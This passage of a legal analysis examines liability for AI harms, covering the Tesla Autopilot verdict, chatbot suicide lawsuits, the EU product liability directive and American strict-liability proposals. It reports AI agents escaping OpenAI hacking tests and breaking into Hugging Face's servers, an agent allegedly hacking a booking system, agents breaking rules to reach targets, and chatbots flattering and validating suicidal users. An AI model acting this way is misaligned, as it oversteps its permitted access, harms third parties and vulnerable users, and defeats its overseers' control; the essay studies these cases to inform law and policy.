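Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is suing OpenAI, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least cut the punitive award. He is therefore asking for a narrow reading of product liability law in the Tesla case while relying on that law in his suit against OpenAI.

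Tesla has better arguments against the punitive award than against liability. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, on facts that Tesla (2025) calls materially identical. Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied that cap to the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives a limit of $127.71 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that, on Bloom's method, a defendant who was 1 per cent to blame for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court used the reduced compensation figure when it reviewed a punitive award in a tobacco case in 2023.

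Tesla says that McGee alone caused the crash. He was careless, and he told the emergency operator so, but Tesla could expect this kind of carelessness and had recorded it 23 times. After Uber's fatal test crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. A civil jury can blame both the person and the company, which seems more accurate in a case like this.

However, the more blame a jury puts on the user, the less the victim is likely to collect. Few drivers could pay McGee's $86 million share, and Tesla does not have to cover it. The same problem would arise if a user carelessly set an AI agent to work and it caused damage. In the Tesla case, the punitive award more than covered McGee's share, but it required proof of gross negligence and may not survive the appeal.

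An injured user is in a weaker position than an injured bystander. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Since 2023, Florida has also barred most claimants from recovering any damages if they were more than half to blame for their own injuries.

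### Products or speech?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide, after a long attachment to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI app, along with its founders and Google. Her case did not depend on anyone wishing him harm. In suits like hers, the families say that the company designed its chatbot to hold users' attention, which would make the injury a by-product of that design.

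Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing mainly that product liability law does not cover services or intangible content and that the First Amendment protects companies from being sued over harmful speech. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed.

Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, describes two cases that Conway considered. A Connecticut court rejected a mother's claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. A Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because that claim concerned how the app worked. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose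 from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

A missing age check would clearly count as a defect in the app, and a character's views on monarchy as ideas. A habit that training has built into everything the chatbot writes, such as flattery, is harder to classify because it results from design but reaches users only as words. American judges will have to work this out case by case, whereas the European Union has settled by statute that software is a product.

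Conway was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because she thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The lack of a human speaker weakened the company's defence, whereas in the hacking cases a developer benefits if no human meant the act. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so another judge could still give the First Amendment more weight.

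Her ruling on Google matters to companies that build agents on someone else's model. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for Character.AI and knew from internal research that such models were dangerous. Conway held that these allegations were enough for Garcia to sue Google as the maker of a defective component and for aiding and abetting.

None of these rulings decided who was at fault, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the law.

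The next rulings may come from California. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco grouped 12 suits over ChatGPT under one judge and paused them until that judge was in place (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, but the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, opposed it. They allege that ChatGPT made their son dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), wrote in late May that courts were still working through the "threshold legal questions" in cases against AI companies.

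### Testing a design: the chatbot that agrees

The lawyers who asked to group the California cases listed the features of ChatGPT that they consider dangerous: it remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy, encourages long conversations and is available at any hour. They also blame its "heightened sycophancy", meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels.

Florida courts use two tests to decide whether a feature like this is a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California also has two tests, but its second favours claimants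 more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The consumer expectations test seems to favor the families, because someone who starts using ChatGPT for homework would not expect it to agree with him that his life is worthless. But people have used these chatbots for only a few years, and OpenAI could reply that everyone knows they are agreeable and sometimes wrong. Much may depend on what the company led people to expect. In the Tesla case, the Chamber argued that no ordinary buyer in 2019 expected a car to overrule a driver who was pressing the accelerator. The claimants answered that Tesla had created that expectation itself. One of its commercials said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee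 had seen it.

For the risk-utility test, the families would need to describe a better chatbot. It might be friendly in ordinary conversation but, when a user mentioned suicide, stop agreeing with him and direct him to human help. OpenAI could evidently adjust how agreeable its chatbot was, since in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. But a chatbot that treated every dark remark as an emergency would interrupt novelists and people who only wanted to talk about a bereavement. The Chamber similarly argues that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

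Risk-utility is the more useful test here, because a jury can compare two versions of a product more easily than it can guess what people expect of a new one. Tesla's opponents could compare its system with Cadillac's Super Cruise, which already stopped drivers from using it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that it met industry standards and that no car of 2019 had all the features the claimants wanted. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* made a similar argument about radios and lost. But Florida law requires juries to judge a design by what was known when the product was made, so a safeguard invented in 2026 could not show that a 2024 chatbot was defective.

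### Who could have used a warning

A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a danger. In Florida, makers have no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and the claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury.

Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, and that McGee had ignored the warnings he got. A less obvious danger is that people stop paying attention when a car steers itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, later found that Autopilot's warnings did not do enough to keep drivers' attention on the road. It also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading.

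Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the risks, and Conway accepted this as enough for a claim. A parent can act on a warning about those risks, but an adult who has come to trust a chatbot more than his family is much less likely to heed a notice at the bottom of the screen, so a safer design matters more for him.

### When the user's own act causes the harm

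In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse is a weak defence if the maker could have foreseen it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a company with that many users must expect some of them to be suicidal.

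Causation is a more serious problem for the families. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or brought about the state of mind that led to it. The families rely on that kind of exception when they argue the chatbot's design created dependence and reinforced despair.

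The plaintiffs in the Tesla case similarly argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. Their experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted without it, and one knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases may have better evidence, because the logs show how a user's messages changed over months. But the logs may also show that the user was in despair before the chatbot said anything harmful.

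### Strangers, and systems nobody sold

Product liability law protects bystanders as well as buyers. Florida extended strict product liability to them in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), and neither Benavides nor Angulo had bought anything from Tesla.

People attacked by chatbot users are now trying to use the same law. One of the 12 California suits concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his delusions about her. Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have sued OpenAI in federal court. They allege that OpenAI's safety staff reviewed the killer's account eight months earlier and urged the company to tell the police, but that its leaders refused. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. In these cases, the alleged harm from the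 product reached the victim through another person's crime. The Tumbler Ridge claim also looks stronger as a negligence claim, because it concerns what OpenAI's staff knew and did more than how they designed the chatbot.

The July intrusion fits product law even less well, because OpenAI never sold the research model. Florida requires the defect to have existed while the maker still had the product, which assumes that the maker later passed it to someone else. The consumer expectations test also assumes there is a consumer, and a duty to warn assumes there is someone to read the warning. Sellers can raise their prices to cover the cost of accidents, but OpenAI was not charging anyone for these agents. A court could still apply risk-utility analysis to a test, but it would be asking whether OpenAI could reasonably have run the test more safely, as it would in a negligence case. Product law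 also generally excludes purely financial loss, so it would not have solved that problem for Hugging Face.

The legal position would have been different if OpenAI had sold the same agents to a customer, and they had broken out of a hacking exercise the customer set them and wrecked a stranger's machines. The stranger, a bystander like Angulo, could have sued OpenAI over the agents' design, and a jury could have divided the blame between OpenAI and the customer.

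## The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. Its definition of a product includes software, so European courts will not have to decide whether software qualifies. The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that implement the directive.

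The original text applied the new rules to products that reached the market after 9 December and the old rules to those that reached it before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. In May 2026 a correction changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the old rules, but an AI system that changes substantially, through an update or its own learning, counts as newly marketed on the day of the change.

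Several states looked likely to miss the deadline. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. In a state that is late, a victim generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Judges there must apply existing national law and interpret it as closely to the directive as its wording allows.

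### Products and manufacturers

The definition covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. AI systems appear by name in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Information is not a product, so an e-book with a dangerous recipe falls outside the law. A chatbot that gives the same recipe is a harder case, because it is software but the recipe is information. Judge Conway faced much the same difficulty with Character.AI. AI agents should cause less trouble here, since an agent that deletes a file or opens a valve does more than provide information.

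A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it made, or puts their own name on it. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it rents the underlying model, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the victim can then claim the whole loss from either company. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue its EU importer or authorised representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and markets it also becomes a manufacturer.

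A business that only uses an agent, as the café chain did with its coffee buyer, is not a manufacturer and is not liable under the directive. Neither are programmers who share free and open-source software outside commercial activity, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for that product's defects.

### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test in American law, and the claimant doesn't have to describe a safer alternative design. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, taking into account the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the products it is likely to work with and the needs of its intended users. Warnings don't make a dangerous product safe. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration,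 a rule that would have weakened Tesla's argument that the driver alone caused the Key Largo crash.

Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The foreseeability defence that developers can raise in negligence cases therefore carries much less weight under the directive, though recitals only guide judges and the victim must still prove a defect.

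Manufacturers usually escape liability if the defect probably appeared after the product reached the market. They cannot use this defence for defects in software, or for a lack of safety updates, while the product remains within their control. A product remains within their control as long as they can supply updates. Most AI developers run their models on their own servers and can change them at any time, so few could use the defence.

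### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very hard if the developer kept all the records to itself, so a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its data and present them in a form the claimant can understand. Judges must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European courts give claimants little access to the other side's files. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules, according to Reed Smith.

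Courts must also presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| If the claimant establishes that... | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
| the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
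| proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI because it applies even after full disclosure. A claimant with a million lines of logs may still be unable to tell why a model did something, and does not have to explain the system's inner workings to show that proof is excessively difficult. But "excessively" is vague, and national courts will settle its meaning case by case. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording. Since member states generally may not adopt stricter or looser rules than the directive's, judges may have to decide whether that wording is lawful.

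### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer can't use the defence merely because it hadn't read the relevant research. According to the recitals, the relevant time lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that can still update its agent after release would therefore have to keep up with new research on agents.

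The defence protects a manufacturer from liability only for defects that nobody could find. Developers know that agents sometimes break rules to reach a target, so the defence would not cover that problem, even though no one knows how to prevent it completely. They would have to argue instead that the public is not entitled to expect a perfect agent. A developer would have a better claim to the defence if a model behaved well in every test that anyone knew how to run and then failed in a way no researcher had described.

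States may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, as Finland is doing, or exclude it for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and serves a public interest such as safety. Germany keeps the defence except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. A state that wanted to exclude it for AI agents would have to define them as a category, justify the measure to the European Commission and normally wait up to six months before adopting it.

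### A consumer's claim

Suppose a woman in Munich buys a household agent in 2027 and asks it to lower her energy bill. The agent turns her hot-water tank down from 60 to 40 degrees, a temperature at which the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease can multiply. She falls ill, spends two weeks in hospital and loses €6,000 in wages. Her illness is an unintended side effect of the agent's attempt to save energy.

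She can claim because she is a person who was injured, and her lost wages count because they result from the injury. The company whose brand is on the agent is its manufacturer. She would ask the court to order the company to disclose the agent's log and its safety tests. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect. If the log showed that the agent had changed the temperature to save electricity, she could argue that anyone is entitled to expect a household agent not to make the water dangerous.

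Causation could be difficult to prove, since people also catch Legionnaires' disease from hotel showers and air-conditioning systems. But the disease is a typical result of keeping a tank lukewarm, so once she had established the defect, the court would presume that it caused her illness. The company could rebut this by showing, for example, that the bacteria in her lungs differed from those in the tank.

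The development risk defence would probably fail, because plumbers have known for decades that these bacteria grow in warm water, and a test with a simulated tank could have exposed the shortcut. The company could not rely on terms of service that excluded liability. A court could reduce her award if she had been careless, but asking for a lower bill is hardly careless. The model's developer might escape liability if it proved that the household company's design or instructions had caused the defect. She would then still recover everything from the household company.

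If someone else shared the blame, she would also be better protected than the victims of the Tesla crash, because the directive doesn't let a third party's fault reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a court in the EU found the car defective, Tesla would owe the bystanders their whole loss instead of a third of it.

### A company's claim

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, copies its files and corrupts a database, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company spends €400,000 on investigators and new machines. It cannot claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons, meaning human beings, have that right.

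The claim would fail even if the victim were one woman who ran the business in her own name, because of the kinds of loss involved:

- The servers are property that she uses exclusively for professional purposes, which the directive excludes.
- The database is also excluded, because she uses it for work. The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. A laptop that she used for both work and family photographs would qualify, but a file that she used for both would not.
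- Copying files does not destroy or corrupt them, and the directive treats leaks as a separate matter for data protection law.
- The investigators' fees are financial loss without any injury or damage that the directive recognises. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy can't support a claim on their own.

If the agent escaped from an internal test, its developer could also defend itself by proving that it had never placed the agent on the market or put it into service. The definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and a company that used an unreleased agent commercially in the EU might be putting it into service. A test on servers in California would not count as putting it into service. If the developer had sold the agent, it would lose this defence, but the other obstacles would remain.

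People whose private files were on those servers could still claim if the agent had destroyed the files and no free backup existed. They no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. The business would have to claim under national tort law and usually prove fault.

The same limits affect customers who lose money. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position that customers bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive's ban on excluding liability by contract would not prevent a contract term to that effect, because the ban covers only liability under the directive.

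### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with fault-based claims of this kind. As Cristina Frattone describes in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the proposal would have let courts order AI providers and users to release technical documents once a claim looked plausible, even before the claimant sued. If the claimant proved the other elements of the tort, courts would also have presumed causation unless the defendant rebutted the presumption.

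That presumption could have helped a company in Hugging Face's position. If the company proved that the developer had carelessly left its monitoring off, it would not also have had to prove that the monitoring would have caught the agents in time. For systems that EU law did not classify as high-risk, however, it would first have had to show that causation was excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would also have covered losses that the product directive does not. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of discrimination by an AI recruitment system, which Derek Mobley alleges against Workday in California.

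In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The technology industry was pressing for simpler rules at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and the American vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks American opposition may have played a part but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the law and national governments had been reluctant.

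Supporters of the withdrawal argue that existing law is enough. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* takes this view, citing ordinary civil liability and the new product rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, says the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules. The proposal also had flaws. Thresholds such as "plausibility" were vague, and it might not have applied where an AI system advised a person who then made the harmful decision. It left the meaning of fault and foreseeability to national law, so companies would still have needed advice on each country's rules.

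Critics reply that the AI Act's fines punish companies but don't compensate victims. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, makes this point and adds that fault and causation remain hard to prove when an AI system makes its own decisions. Axel Voss, a German conservative, worried in 2024 that the proposed AI liability rules would overlap with the product rules, but he still saw enough "loopholes" to go ahead with them, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

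The argument that existing law is enough works for the woman in Munich, whom the product directive protects well, but not for the hacked company, which the directive excludes entirely. The withdrawn proposal, however, would have given that company only limited help. The company would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, and whether it could recover its clean-up costs would have depended on where it sued, since French courts compensate purely financial loss much more readily than German ones.

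The agents' escapes in 2026 reopened the debate, partly because they happened before any product was on sale (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, now wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Under such an act, the developer could no longer defend itself by arguing that it never marketed the agent. To help a hacked company, the act would also have to let businesses claim compensation and to recognise the cost of cleaning up as a loss.

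## The CLAIM Act and liability without fault

American legislators have also been drafting liability rules in response to the escapes of 2026. The draft that departs furthest from negligence is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would hold AI developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a news release of 7 October, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan said that the act concerns harm caused by developers' agents.

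According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the CLAIM Act would most help third parties, who would find it easier to sue developers. Hugging Face was a third party to OpenAI's tests, and so was the roaster that received the café chain's false complaint. If developers could not use reasonable care as a defence, claimants like these would not need to establish what a developer's staff knew and when. They would still need a loss that the law recognises, so a company like Hugging Face would gain little from a no-fault rule that did not cover the cost of cleaning up servers.

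Trahan released the text as a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The Trump administration also says it wants AI companies to be liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". But he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Existing law mostly requires proof of fault, so Bessent and Trahan can agree that developers should be liable and still disagree about whether a careful developer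 should pay. The Hawley–Murphy bill is closer to a negligence standard. Stanciuc describes it as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, but only for catastrophic harm. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not avoid liability through arbitration clauses, waivers or contracts that shift it to their customers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a summary that the bill would leave existing claims, including negligence, in place. In 2023, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommended strict liability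 for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that victims would otherwise have to sue hostile actors who had little money.

### A flooded mine

All these proposals resemble a rule that English judges made in a case about a reservoir. In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build one. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, the water burst down the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Fletcher could not show that Rylands had been careless, because Rylands had not known about the shafts and had chosen competent people. The contractors were also not Rylands's employees.

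Fletcher won anyway. Mr Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He compared the water to straying cattle and to fumes from a chemical works. The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), although Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Later English judges narrowed the rule further by requiring that the defendant could have foreseen the type of damage and by excluding claims for personal injury.

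American judges were divided at first. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a paper company's steam boiler had exploded and landed on a neighbour's property, and New York's highest court refused to follow *Rylands*. The court reasoned that society needed "factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads", and that people had to accept some of the risk in return for the general benefit. Courts eventually accepted strict liability for a short list of activities, of which blasting is the standard example. If a flying stone from a demolition firm's blast hits a passer-by, the firm must pay even if it used the dynamite as carefully as anyone could.

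The second edition of the Restatement gives six factors for deciding what belongs on that list. The table applies them to the training and testing of frontier models.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Agents have repeatedly broken out of tests | Serious incidents are few compared with the number of runs |
| Likely harm is great | A capable agent could damage infrastructure | The known break-ins injured nobody |
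| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Nobody can guarantee how a model will behave | Monitoring and isolation remove much of it |
| Not in common usage | Very few companies train such models | Hundreds of millions of people use the results |
| Unsuitable place | Tests sometimes run on machines that can reach the internet | A developer can move them to isolated machines |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The harm could be catastrophic | The models are useful in medicine, science and business |

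The third edition reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The drafters left out value to the community as a separate factor.

### Weil, Calo and a leaking railway car

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that training and deploying the most advanced models meets this test. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he reasons that developers do not know how to make such systems reliably safe, so a serious risk remains even when they take reasonable care. A risk can be highly significant because the possible harm is enormous, even if it is unlikely. Building frontier models is also uncommon, even though many people use them. He thinks judges could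 therefore impose strict liability without waiting for a statute.

Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks developers would still have reason to be careful, because negligence law has already pushed companies towards better computer security. His prediction fits the history, since the New York judges who excused the boiler's owner in 1873 also gave social usefulness as much of their reason. Judges who use the six factors can still give that reason.

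*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows another obstacle to strict liability. In 1979 a railway car carrying acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a yard near Chicago. The company that ran the yard had to pay almost $1 million for the clean-up and sued the chemical's manufacturer under strict liability. The Seventh Circuit rejected that claim. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the leak had happened because somebody was careless with the car, and that negligence law could deal with carelessness. He added that the danger has to lie in the activity, so making a dangerous substance does not by itself make a company strictly liable for what others do with it.

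Both points could help OpenAI. It had monitoring software but did not apply it to the July tests, so a judge could conclude that the intrusion came from a careless test and proves little about careful ones. A developer that only supplies a model could argue that its customer carries on the dangerous activity. The third edition also requires physical harm, which means injury to people or damage to tangible property and so does not cover the copying of a file.

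To apply the common-usage requirement, judges would have to decide what the activity is. Few companies transmit electricity, yet the third edition treats electricity lines as common because they run through every town. AI agents are spreading in the same way. Axios reports that an Australian asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If the activity is using agents, it is becoming common. But almost nobody trains frontier models or tests how well they can attack software, so Weil has the better argument if the activity is defined that way. Testing a model for dangerous skills fits the two requirements best, and the fit would be stronger if someone showed that well-guarded tests often go wrong.

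In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. If Calo is right about the courts, legislators will have to make any change to strict liability.

### Why care is not enough

The main economic argument for liability without fault comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), he distinguished how carefully people choose to do something from how much of it they choose to do. Both choices affect how many accidents happen. A motorist can reduce the risk by driving slowly and checking his mirrors, or by driving less.

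Shavell's model can describe a developer that runs *z* tests and spends *x* on care for each. The expected loss to outsiders from each test is *l*(*x*), which falls as care increases, and the tests are worth *b*(*z*) to the developer. If nobody else benefits, the total gain to society is

*b*(*z*) − *z*[*x* + *l*(*x*)].

The right amount of care, *x*\*, makes *x* + *l*(*x*) as small as possible. Strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to choose it. Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm, so it minimizes the total cost. Under negligence it takes exactly the care the court requires, because it then owes nothing.

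The rules differ in their effect on *z*. Under negligence, a careful developer keeps adding tests as long as the next one is worth more than *x*\*. It ignores the residual risk, *l*(*x*\*), because the victims bear it. Under strict liability, each extra test must be worth at least *x*\* + *l*(*x*\*), so the developer stops sooner and at the right point.

Suppose a test run is worth $3,000 to a developer. Without precautions, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss to an outsider. Precautions costing $2,000 reduce the chance to 1 in 5,000.

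| | Careless run | Careful run |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of care | $0 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Developer's expected result under negligence | −$7,000 | +$1,000 |
| Developer's expected result under strict liability | −$7,000 | −$1,000 |
| Result for everyone together | −$7,000 | −$1,000 |

The precautions prevent $8,000 of expected harm for $2,000, so Learned Hand's formula requires them. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes them makes $1,000 and owes nothing if the run goes wrong, so it can profitably go ahead. But the run still causes outsiders $2,000 of expected harm, twice what the developer gains. Strict liability would stop the run by making the developer pay for that harm.

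Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to invent better precautions. If its engineers found a way to cut the chance of harm to 1 in 20,000 for the same $2,000, the expected harm would fall to $500. The run would then be worth doing and would go ahead under strict liability too. Under negligence, the developer would have little to gain from this research, because courts judge it by the precautions already available.

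In principle, a court could reach the same result with Hand's formula by treating "don't run the test" as a precaution. Stopping the careful run costs the developer $1,000 and saves $2,000, so going ahead is negligent. Courts seldom reason this way because they would have to know what each run was worth to the company, and because juries are much better at deciding whether someone should have read an alert than whether a research programme should have been a third smaller. In a blatant case, though, a jury might well decide that nobody should have run the test at all.

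Shavell's argument applies mainly when the victims are strangers to the injurer. Customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, so the seller will make less of it under either rule. Hugging Face could not influence OpenAI in this way. Trahan's concern with third parties therefore matches the theory quite closely.

### Who else gains, and who else could take care

The example includes only the developer's gains. Suppose the same run also exposes a flaw in widely used software, and repairing it is worth $1,500 to people who pay the developer nothing. The careful run now produces a net benefit of $500, but it would still cost the developer $1,000 under strict liability, so the developer cancels it. This is the calculation behind Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence. Any benefit to others above $1,000 makes the run worthwhile overall, and a test that teaches a developer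 how to prevent a disaster could easily be worth far more.

It is odd, however, to fund these benefits through the losses of whichever company an agent happens to attack. Governments could pay developers for useful safety tests, as software companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Developers would then pay for the harm their tests cause and be paid for the benefits. But governments may be slow to set up such payments, and without them strict liability will stop some tests that should happen.

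A second objection is that victims' behavior also affects the risk. A company that could save millions in a break-in by spending a few hundred dollars on backups has less reason to do so if it expects the developer to pay for everything. A court can deal with that by reducing a careless claimant's award, but it can't easily deal with a company that puts more and more of its business on exposed servers, each adequately protected. The amount of business the company exposes is the victim's version of *z*. Shavell showed that where both sides' activity affects the risk, none of the usual liability rules leads both of them to choose the right amount of it.

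The strength of this objection depends on who can easily prevent the harm. Hugging Face could fix flaws in its systems, and later did, but it could not watch OpenAI's agents or switch them off. Few companies would neglect their security in the hope that a developer would reimburse them, since lawsuits are slow and never restore everything. The objection is stronger for everyday agents, because a shop or supplier can often prevent trouble by asking for confirmation of an unusual order.

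Strict liability can also be a poor incentive for practical reasons. A small developer may not have $10 million to lose. A large one may move its tests to a country with a more lenient rule, or stop publishing its incidents. Victims would probably bring more claims, and courts would still have to decide what an agent did and how much harm it caused. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that the rule would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues. That is true of the risk developers create, but society would still lose out if fear of liability led a developer to withhold a useful model.

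### Mixed schemes

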